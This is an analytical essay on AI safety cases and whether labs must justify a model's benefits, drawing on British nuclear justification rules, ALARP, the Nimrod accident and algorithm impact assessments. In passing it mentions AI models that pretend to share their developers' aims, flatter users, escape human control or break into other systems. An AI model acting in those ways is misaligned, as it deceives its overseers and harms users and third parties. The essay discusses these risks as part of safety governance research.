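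Once the safety case is complete, someone other than its author writes a dissent report, which covers any holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI carries out a plan to pause all affected runs.

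These are good rules for finding defeaters. Experiments by Tetlock and colleagues suggest that whoever writes a case will mostly defend it, so it makes sense to have someone else look for its faults. OpenAI also wants the argument before a run starts or continues, when stopping is easier than at launch.

But nothing in OpenAI's opening statement or in the summary by 卜 requires the team to explain why the run should happen. The requirements cover how to conduct a run safely and how to investigate if it goes wrong. Although a leader might veto a run that seems safe but pointless, the team doesn't have to argue that the run is worthwhile. OpenAI presumably decides elsewhere whether a run is worth the money, but a run can be in the company's interest without justifying a risk to other people.

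A safety case could include a short section on the new model's purpose, explaining what the team expects the model to do better, who would benefit, and why a smaller run or a few months' wait would not be enough. OpenAI had such options in August, when it let smaller runs continue and held back its largest one.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the company's approach to the rest of a model's life cycle, covering research, use by staff and public release. Its headings for these stages concern containing models, testing and monitoring them, and protecting against misuse. A lab could also ask, at the start of each stage, what that stage is for.

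### Objections from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who also work at York, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have left out much of the method. Habli co-wrote both this critique and the BIG proposal.

Their main complaint is that AI researchers mostly write a safety case to support a decision to deploy, whereas safety engineers start one when development begins and keep updating it until the system is retired. As a result, AI researchers tend to argue that a model is safe because they looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find it. In aerospace, engineers test what happens when a bird hits an engine, but the engine is safe because of a long series of decisions they made to reduce the chance of harm.

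This is a strong objection, and it matters for decision justification too, because a lab has fewer alternatives as development goes on. Before training, it can consider leaving material about biological weapons out of the data. Once the model exists, that would mean starting again, so a lab that waits until launch week to list its alternatives will mostly be choosing between options for filters and access.

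AI researchers have a partial reply. Clymer and colleagues said they focused on deployment and that others could adapt their method to training. Buhl and colleagues mentioned that some industries prepare a safety case before building anything. OpenAI's guidelines now apply the idea to training runs, which partly addresses the complaint.

Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments themselves. One published example attaches evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is sufficient. This is easy to fix, but it's a useful warning for readers of system cards, where a page of test scores often has to serve as the argument.

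Another objection concerns which harms count. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model pursuing a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage. A model that flatters its users might harm their mental health without causing a catastrophe. A lab can reasonably reply that a safety case about one kind of danger is easier to write and check. But an argument for adopting a measure has to include its ordinary drawbacks, so a lab whose safety case covers only catastrophes will have to assess those drawbacks separately.

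Their criticism of "risk cases" is less convincing. Clymer and colleagues recommended that reviewers read an argument that the system is dangerous alongside the safety case, as if the system were on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history doesn't show that an opposing argument would be useless for AI. OpenAI's dissent report is a similar idea and seems to be one of the better parts of the guidelines.

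AI researchers recommend safety cases partly because other industries have used them for decades. If they abandon the methods those industries use, they can no longer rely on that record. This objection is sound, but the record is weaker than it may appear. Buhl and colleagues say there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Habli and colleagues say that industries adopt them because they look sensible, without conclusive evidence. Both York papers also warn that safety cases can turn into paperwork, and Habli and colleagues cite the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006 as an example.

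In Feakins and colleagues' own example, the top-level claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Its branches cover weapons-related abilities and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, with controls for each during development, deployment and afterwards. This is more thorough than a case written at launch, but none of the branches gives a reason to build the system. Feakins and colleagues come closest when they discuss residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. They say that regulators, users and developers need to decide how much of it to tolerate. Users, at least, have a reason to bring up what they gain from the system when making that decision.

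### Whether labs will write convincing ones

*AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses safety cases strong enough to show that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Greenblatt expects companies to fail to make such a case if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, and he does not expect that failure to make them slow down voluntarily.

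OpenAI's pause in August and Anthropic's in November are some evidence against the second prediction, because both companies gave up time to improve their safeguards. But OpenAI disclosed that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and released it within a month. A company willing to pause for a few weeks may still be unwilling to wait as long as a high-assurance safety case would take.

Greenblatt also worries about how safety cases affect the people who write them. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks the approach has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so his criticism applies to the version that AI researchers have adopted. This answers part of the worry, but an engineer who collects evidence all year for a document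 that must conclude "safe" still has a motive to prefer some evidence to the rest. The forum post *should the ai safety community prioritize safety cases* also says that asking people to build an argument for safety may encourage motivated reasoning.

The post also quotes Joshua Clymer, who expects most of the value of safety cases to come from helping researchers think more clearly. He says that thinking about safety cases led him to understand problems such as faults too rare for tests to reveal. If he is right, safety cases could be worth writing even if no lab ever completes a convincing one. But researchers would have to be willing to write down the defeaters they can't answer, and they may do that more freely in a research paper than in a document their employer needs for a launch.

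Some people in the industry want to use safety cases to control the speed of AI development. Under this plan, a company would have to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and halt development until it had dealt with their concerns. Westover (2026) objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make judgements without a principled basis, under great pressure to let companies continue. Companies might then carry on as dangerously as before, but with the auditors' approval.

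Someone who favours the plan could reply that an imperfect review is better than none, and that auditors will improve with practice. Westover agrees that risk assessment is important but doesn't want to wait for it to mature before slowing AI development. Westover estimates that the US leads China by several months, which would leave some room to slow down, but admits that pausing for too long could let an adversary build powerful AI first or delay the benefits of AI.

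Westover's other main objection would hold even if the auditors were perfect. If a magic box could show whether deploying a given model in a given way would cause direct harm, Westover thinks relying on the box alone would still be a mistake. A hostile state might steal a dangerous method that a company had developed but never deployed. Governments might also need more warning than the box would give, because they can't negotiate an international agreement at the last minute. And a company that promises to stop when things become dangerous is harder to believe than one that stops now.

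Westover thinks a competent organisation would ideally decide at every moment how much AI research, and what kind, is good to do. Companies and governments could not agree on that or write it into law, so Westover proposes simpler rules as a stopgap, such as a ban on using any model for AI research until it is six months old. A company could obey such a rule without writing a safety case, but whoever imposed the rule would have to justify it and explain why the delay should be six months rather than two.

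## How other industries have handled the two questions

In radiation protection, somebody has to show that an activity is worth its harm before anybody works on reducing that harm. The rule comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an expert body whose recommendations shape British law. ICRP's *The System of Radiological Protection is anchored in three fundamental principles* sets them out:

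1. **Justification.** A decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should "do more good than harm".
2. **Optimisation.** Doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors.
3. **Dose limits.** Nobody's total dose from regulated activities may exceed a fixed limit, however much other people benefit. Medical treatment is exempt.

The British limit on radiation exposure is 1 millisievert a year for a member of the public and 20 for someone who works with radiation. The average person in Britain receives about 2.6 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources, which don't count towards the limit.

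The first two principles apply in that order. According to ICRP's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection*, optimisation is meant for situations already judged to be justified. A company therefore can't defend a pointless use of radiation by keeping the dose tiny. British law, for example, bans manufacturers from deliberately adding radioactive substances to toys and jewellery, however well they engineer the product.

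The principle also applies at more than one level. The government decides whether a type of medical scan is justified in general, but a doctor or other qualified professional must still justify each patient's scan. A hospital can't use the general approval to defend an X-ray that the patient didn't need.

### One reactor, two approvals

Britain applies the principle through *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004*. A practice is justified if its economic, social or other benefits outweigh the harm it may do to health. Nobody may introduce a new class of practice, such as a new type of reactor, until the government has found it justified. Anyone who ignores an order to stop an unjustified practice can be fined or imprisoned.

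Under the UK Government's guidance, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2019), an applicant submits an appraisal of the benefits and drawbacks, which must cover waste disposal and the eventual dismantling of the plant. The minister who decides must be "functionally separate" from anyone promoting the practice. Because the energy department is responsible for nuclear power, the environment secretary has made the justification decisions on it since 2020.

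A different body, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), deals with safety. It assesses an operator's safety case before licensing a site or letting a reactor run, and it can halt work at any time. The British nuclear industry was the first to have formal safety cases, in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. The ONR's inspectors don't have to decide whether the country needs the electricity, because that is the minister's decision.

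The 470-megawatt Rolls-Royce small modular reactor has been going through design assessment and justification at the same time. Regulators have assessed the design in three steps, which the ONR expected to take 57 months in total. Nuclear News reported the completion of the first step in *First step in Rolls-Royce SMR design assessment completed* (2023). The design assessment is voluntary, but justification is compulsory, as Truman points out in *Rolls‑Royce SMR receives positive justification decision*.

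| Date | Is the reactor worth its harm? | Is the design safe enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | | Regulators finish step 1 |
| July 2024 | The industry's trade body applies for a decision | Regulators finish step 2 |
| October–December 2025 | Public consultation | Step 3 continues |
| 13 March 2026 | The environment secretary finds the reactor justified | Step 3 continues |
| July 2026 | Parliament approves the decision | Step 3 continues |
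| December 2026 | | Step 3 due to end |

In the UK Government's *Justification decision on the Rolls Royce SMR*, the environment secretary listed climate benefits, a reliable electricity supply and up to 3,000 on-site jobs at the peak of construction. The main drawbacks were radiation, waste and a possible accident, which the secretary thought unlikely but which could cost tens of billions of pounds.

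The secretary had to make this decision before Rolls-Royce had finished the design, so nobody knew exactly how much radiation the reactor would release. The application therefore assumed that the most exposed members of the public would receive the most that British rules allow from a new nuclear facility, 0.3 millisieverts a year, which is about 12% of the average person's dose. If the benefits outweigh the harm at that dose, they also outweigh it at any lower dose, and the regulators will enforce the limit.

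This partly answers the objection that nobody can judge whether to adopt a measure without knowing how well it works. The decision-maker can assume the worst performance the rules permit, provided someone will enforce them. An AI lab could do the same by asking whether it would still want a filter that blocked as many harmless requests as the lab was prepared to allow. The method works less well for accidents. The secretary admitted that the effects of an accident could not be fully quantified, and relied on the safety regulators to keep the risk low.

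### What the minister didn't have to ask

The decision covers most of the five-item test. It states a purpose, the benefits and the drawbacks, and the law allows it to be reversed, since anybody can request a review when important new evidence appears. It is weakest on alternatives, because the guidance doesn't require an applicant to compare a practice with others that would deliver the same benefits.

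The secretary still compared nuclear power with other sources, finding that it emits much less carbon than gas, even gas with carbon capture, and about as much as renewables. But the secretary could not say what the reactor's electricity would cost. When the House of Lords debated the decision on 7 July, Lord Roborough asked how the cost would compare with other sources. In a reply reprinted in Westminster Brief's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026), the minister said the government considers cost-effectiveness separately. Another peer supported the decision but worried that nuclear projects would take money and attention from faster renewable projects.

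Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, of the University of Sussex, argue more broadly in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government is pushing to deregulate nuclear power without ever comparing it with cheaper and faster alternatives. The justification process can't settle their objection, because a reactor may do more good than harm and still be a worse choice than a wind farm. Similarly, the broad filter discussed earlier could be better than no filter and worse than a narrow one.

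An applicant does not have to discuss rival technologies, but under the guidance someone may later ask for a review of an existing practice because of new evidence about other technologies with the same objective. So a much better way of generating electricity could reopen the question of whether a reactor is justified.

The public had little chance to discuss them either. The consultation covered whether the reactor was a new class of practice, whether the government had defined it properly, and whether the application contained enough information, but not whether the benefits outweighed the harm. The government had planned a second consultation, on the proposed decision, but cancelled it because it considered the evidence so clear that another round would serve no useful purpose.

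The judge is also less independent of the promoter than it sounds. The environment secretary doesn't run energy policy, but belongs to the same government as the energy secretary. One public body had awarded the design a grant of up to £210 million in 2021, and another had chosen it as the preferred bidder for Britain's first small reactors. A refusal in March 2026 would have wrecked a project the government had already announced for a site in Wales. Still, a minister has to publish reasons and get Parliament's approval, which is more than anyone requires of an AI company that judges the benefits of its own work.

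### Whether anyone has been refused

The 2004 regulations allow a practice to be refused as not justified, and provide for reviews of such decisions. But there is no well-known case of a British minister refusing a reactor design under them. The large reactor designs now being built in Britain passed, as did a Hitachi boiling-water design that has not been built there. The UK Government's *Decisions determined before JoPIIRR came to force in 2004* lists an earlier decision, from 1993, that approved the THORP plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel.

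Approvals alone can't show whether the process deters bad proposals or is a formality that nobody can fail. Companies may drop weak proposals before applying, especially since the guidance advises them to apply before they have spent much money. The industry's trade body also often makes the application, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Rolls-Royce SMR gains justification*, and it has little reason to sponsor a design that the government dislikes.

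The process also covers much smaller decisions. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation application register* (2013), the Home Office has applied to X-ray the cabs of lorries arriving at British ports while the drivers are still inside. The public would benefit if the scans found smuggled goods or people, while the drivers would receive the radiation. This would test the process better than another reactor application, because the people who bear the harm are easy to identify and gain little from the scan.

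Nuclear power may soon face less of this scrutiny. The UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), by a taskforce under the economist John Fingleton, recommended abolishing justification for new light-water reactors, the most common kind, arguing that other stages of regulation already serve the purpose. One of its proposals was to count a reactor as justified once it had planning permission, a site licence or a pass in step 2 of the design assessment.

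The government agreed with the aim and planned a single application to cover all light-water reactors, according to Truman. This is reasonable because these reactors have similar benefits, so a minister gains little by weighing them again each time. The design assessment covers safety, security and environmental protection, as World Nuclear News' *Rolls-Royce SMR progresses to final step of UK assessment* explains. Letting it replace justification would be a bigger change, because a reactor would then count as worth having if its design was good. Planning permission would be a better substitute, since planners consider whether a power station is needed.

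### As low as reasonably practicable

Once the government has approved a practice, British safety law requires its risks to be kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An employer is excused from preventing a risk only if the burden of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This rule goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about a miner who died when part of a tunnel collapsed. The judges held that an employer should weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it.

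Suppose a chemical plant will on average cause one death over its lifetime, and the owner values preventing a death at £2 million. A better valve would cost £2 million and prevent half a death on average, a benefit of £1 million. The cost is twice the benefit, which is not grossly disproportionate, so the owner must fit the valve. A second containment wall would cost £40 million and prevent another 0.2 deaths, a benefit of £400,000. The cost is 100 times the benefit, so the owner may refuse to build it. The plant then meets the standard with 0.5 expected deaths remaining.

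The ALARP calculation compares the plant as it is with the plant plus one more safeguard, so the result is the same whether the plant makes cancer drugs or scented candles. In theory, closing the plant is also a way to reduce the risk, and the sacrifice would be everything the plant produces. An owner who had to weigh closure this way would be doing something close to justification. In practice, people use ALARP to decide how to run an activity they already mean to continue.

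Safety regulators can stop an activity that is too dangerous. The ONR sets a "Basic Safety Level", a level of risk that a new facility should not exceed. This limit is based on risk alone, so a useless plant below it can continue while a valuable one above it may not.

There are good reasons for this. A factory inspector who had to judge the value of every product would have enormous power over the economy and no special skill in using it. The market also tests whether most products are useful, because customers stop buying what they don't want. That test fails when the people at risk aren't the customers, which is presumably why radiation has a separate rule. It also fails for someone who has never used an AI model but might be harmed by one.

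OpenAI's test for releasing a model, that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, resembles ALARP in this respect. A safety regulator can use such a test because somebody else has usually decided whether to go ahead, but OpenAI has to make that decision as well.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's makers and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for it the year before.

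Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the accident for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that escaped fuel had reached a very hot pipe. The safety case was meant to find such dangers, and he thought a competent one would have prevented the accident. But the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems, which did most of the work on it, left more than 40% of the hazards it had identified open and more than 30% unclassified.

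The engineers were not deciding whether Britain should have the Nimrod, which had been in service since 1969. The safety case came decades after every important choice about the aircraft's design. The mid-air refuelling equipment dated from 1982, when the air force needed it in a hurry for the Falklands War. That was probably a good reason to accept some extra danger then. Nobody used the safety case to ask whether the reason, or the hurried design, was still good enough in peacetime, which is the kind of question the fifth item of the test is meant to prompt.

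The accident shows how a document can give false confidence. An officer worried about the fuel system might have asked for an inspection if there had been no safety case, but with one in place could assume that experts had already looked. A system card with 15 pages on safeguards could have the same effect on an official who has no time to check them. Anthropic's failure to consider its contractor platforms is a milder parallel.

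### Leveson's objection and the reply

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the safety-case method itself encourages *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence of what one already believes. An engineer who has to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe by working out how it could cause harm, and then change the design to prevent it.

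Leveson's argument fits the Nimrod accident well, as well as the experiments by Tetlock and colleagues, in which people who had already taken a position spent most of their effort defending it. But an accident that fits her theory is not evidence of how often safety cases go wrong. Engineers can also be biased without writing a safety case, since a company that wants to sell an aircraft will be inclined to believe it is safe.

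Defenders reply that Leveson is describing bad practice. Feakins and colleagues write that in a proper safety case, engineers first look for hazards, assess them and control them, then record the results in the argument. They call the bad version "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. Haddon-Cave took a similar view and wanted to keep the method but make the documents shorter and easier to understand, and to rename them "risk cases" so that writers would think about danger.

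This reply is fair up to a point. A written argument gives critics something to attack, and Haddon-Cave could show exactly where the Nimrod safety case had failed partly because it existed on paper. But if defenders call every failed safety case improper, no accident can ever count against the method. They need to say in advance what a proper safety case looks like and how often organisations manage to produce one.

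The nuclear industry has the longest experience with these two questions and still finds them difficult. The UK's chief nuclear inspector, quoted by S&P Global, supports a "safety case reset" to remove unnecessary complexity and duplication, and said this would require regulators and companies to change their mindset.

### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Researchers have not established that safety cases reduce accidents. The largest attempt to collect the evidence is probably a 2017 report for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, who reviewed more than 50 publications and interviewed practitioners. They set out the evidence for and against each of seven claimed benefits. Most of this evidence is expert opinion and case studies, which can show how a safety case helped a team find a mistake but not whether fewer people die in industries that require safety cases.

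Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But it also put a new regulator in charge of offshore safety, and companies improved their equipment and training. If accidents fell afterwards, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible.

The effect of safety cases is also hard to measure because disasters are rare. Suppose an industry has one disaster every ten years on average, and safety cases cut the rate in half. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 68 disasters, which would take about 450 years of records before the change and 450 after. They could save time by pooling several industries or by counting near misses. But the number of near misses recorded depends on how willing people are to report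 them, and a safety case may change that too.

Lack of proof is therefore weak evidence that safety cases don't work, but it does mean that an AI company can't treat writing one as evidence of safety in itself, the way a doctor might rely on a drug that has passed clinical trials. Even a long accident record would only measure safety, because a method could halve the number of accidents without improving decisions about which aircraft to build.

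### Forms that begin with "why"

Some newer assessments make the writer begin with the reasons. In 2021, researchers at Utrecht University designed one for the Dutch government, called the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment. It is for public bodies that are thinking of using an algorithm, for instance to select welfare claims for investigation. A team of officials, lawyers and technical staff discusses the questions in order:

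1. **Why?** What problem does the organisation want to solve, what values are at stake, and what is the legal basis?
2. **What?** What data will go into the algorithm, and how will it work?
3. **How?** How will staff use the results, and who will oversee them?

In a fourth part, on human rights, the team identifies any right the algorithm would restrict. It then applies much the same proportionality test that British judges apply to sanctions, which includes checking whether a less intrusive method would work.

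Asking about purpose first lets a team stop before it spends months on data and accuracy. The makers of the satirical mulching machine would have had to explain on the first page why they wanted to turn elderly people into food. They could still have given a bad reason, such as nutrition, because a form can require a reason but can't ensure that it is a good one.

European data protection law covers both questions more narrowly. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must carry out an assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must cover whether the use is necessary and proportionate "in relation to the purposes", as well as the risks and the safeguards.

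Applying such a test to ChatGPT's age prediction would mean checking whether OpenAI needs to study the hours at which people are active, or whether parental controls and a stated age would protect teenagers well enough. The test therefore covers the alternatives that the British rules on radiation leave out. But it mostly takes the purpose as given. A company with a lawful but trivial purpose could show that it used no more data than it needed, and any reason to object would have to come from elsewhere in the law.

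There is little evidence on how well people fill in either form. In 2024, Utrecht researchers published lessons from 15 uses of the Dutch assessment in public bodies. Those bodies were probably more enthusiastic about it than average, and the university had a stake in the method. A stronger test would have outsiders score completed forms from a random sample of organisations and count the projects that officials dropped or changed after the first part.

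Courts have occasionally examined a single assessment. In 2020, the English Court of Appeal ruled on South Wales Police's use of facial recognition, in a case brought by Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident. The judges found the force's data protection assessment deficient because it did not properly address how much freedom officers had to choose whom to look for and where. They nevertheless agreed that the police's use of the cameras on the occasions in question had been proportionate, meaning that in their view the benefits had outweighed the intrusion. An outsider who had only the written assessment could not have relied on it to reach that conclusion.

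Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that NIST, the American standards agency, already asks organisations in a voluntary framework to specify why they are developing an AI system. They also report that companies are uneven in documenting what their systems are for, and that most do not systematically list the ways people might misuse them.

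### What AI lacks

The British reactor decision was possible partly because the technology changes slowly. Pressurised-water reactors have run for thousands of reactor-years, and the Rolls-Royce design uses the same kind of fuel as existing ones. Ziosi and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no comparable scientific consensus because the technology is changing so fast. Most AI risk standards also predate general-purpose models and cover systems that do one job.

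The breadth of those models causes a separate problem. Under the British guidance, one justification decision can cover a class of practice only if its uses have broadly similar benefits and drawbacks. A reactor makes heat and electricity, but an AI model helps one customer write a birthday poem, another look for a new antibiotic and a third break into a computer, so releasing a general-purpose model would be too broad a class. A regulator could define narrower classes, such as offering automated hacking tools to the general public, and decide on each. But it would miss uses that nobody had foreseen.

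AI also lacks an independent judge of benefit. A minister who weighs a reactor's benefits may be under political pressure but doesn't own shares in the company that designed it. When Anthropic concludes that it passes a societal cost-benefit test, it has set the test, supplied the evidence and judged the result itself. Governments could judge the result instead, though many are also customers of the labs or hope to beat other countries in AI. A British decision would also apply only in Britain, even though a misused model could cause harm anywhere.

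Time may be the hardest thing to provide. UK Parliament's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026) dates the final vote on the Rolls-Royce reactor to 13 July, two years after the application. In those two years Anthropic released Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, among other models. OpenAI put Astra on sale 27 days after disclosing that the model might have critical hacking abilities. A minister working at the pace of nuclear regulation would still have been weighing a model's benefits after customers had stopped using it.

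Some of the delay was avoidable. The government received the reactor application in July 2024 and did not open its consultation until October 2025. A faster process for AI could also consider a class of models before any company had one to sell, much as Britain now plans to do with light-water reactors. It would have to start early, because an AI model can be stolen, or can break into another company's systems, before its developer has decided whether to release it, whereas a reactor that exists only on paper can't hurt anyone while a minister decides.
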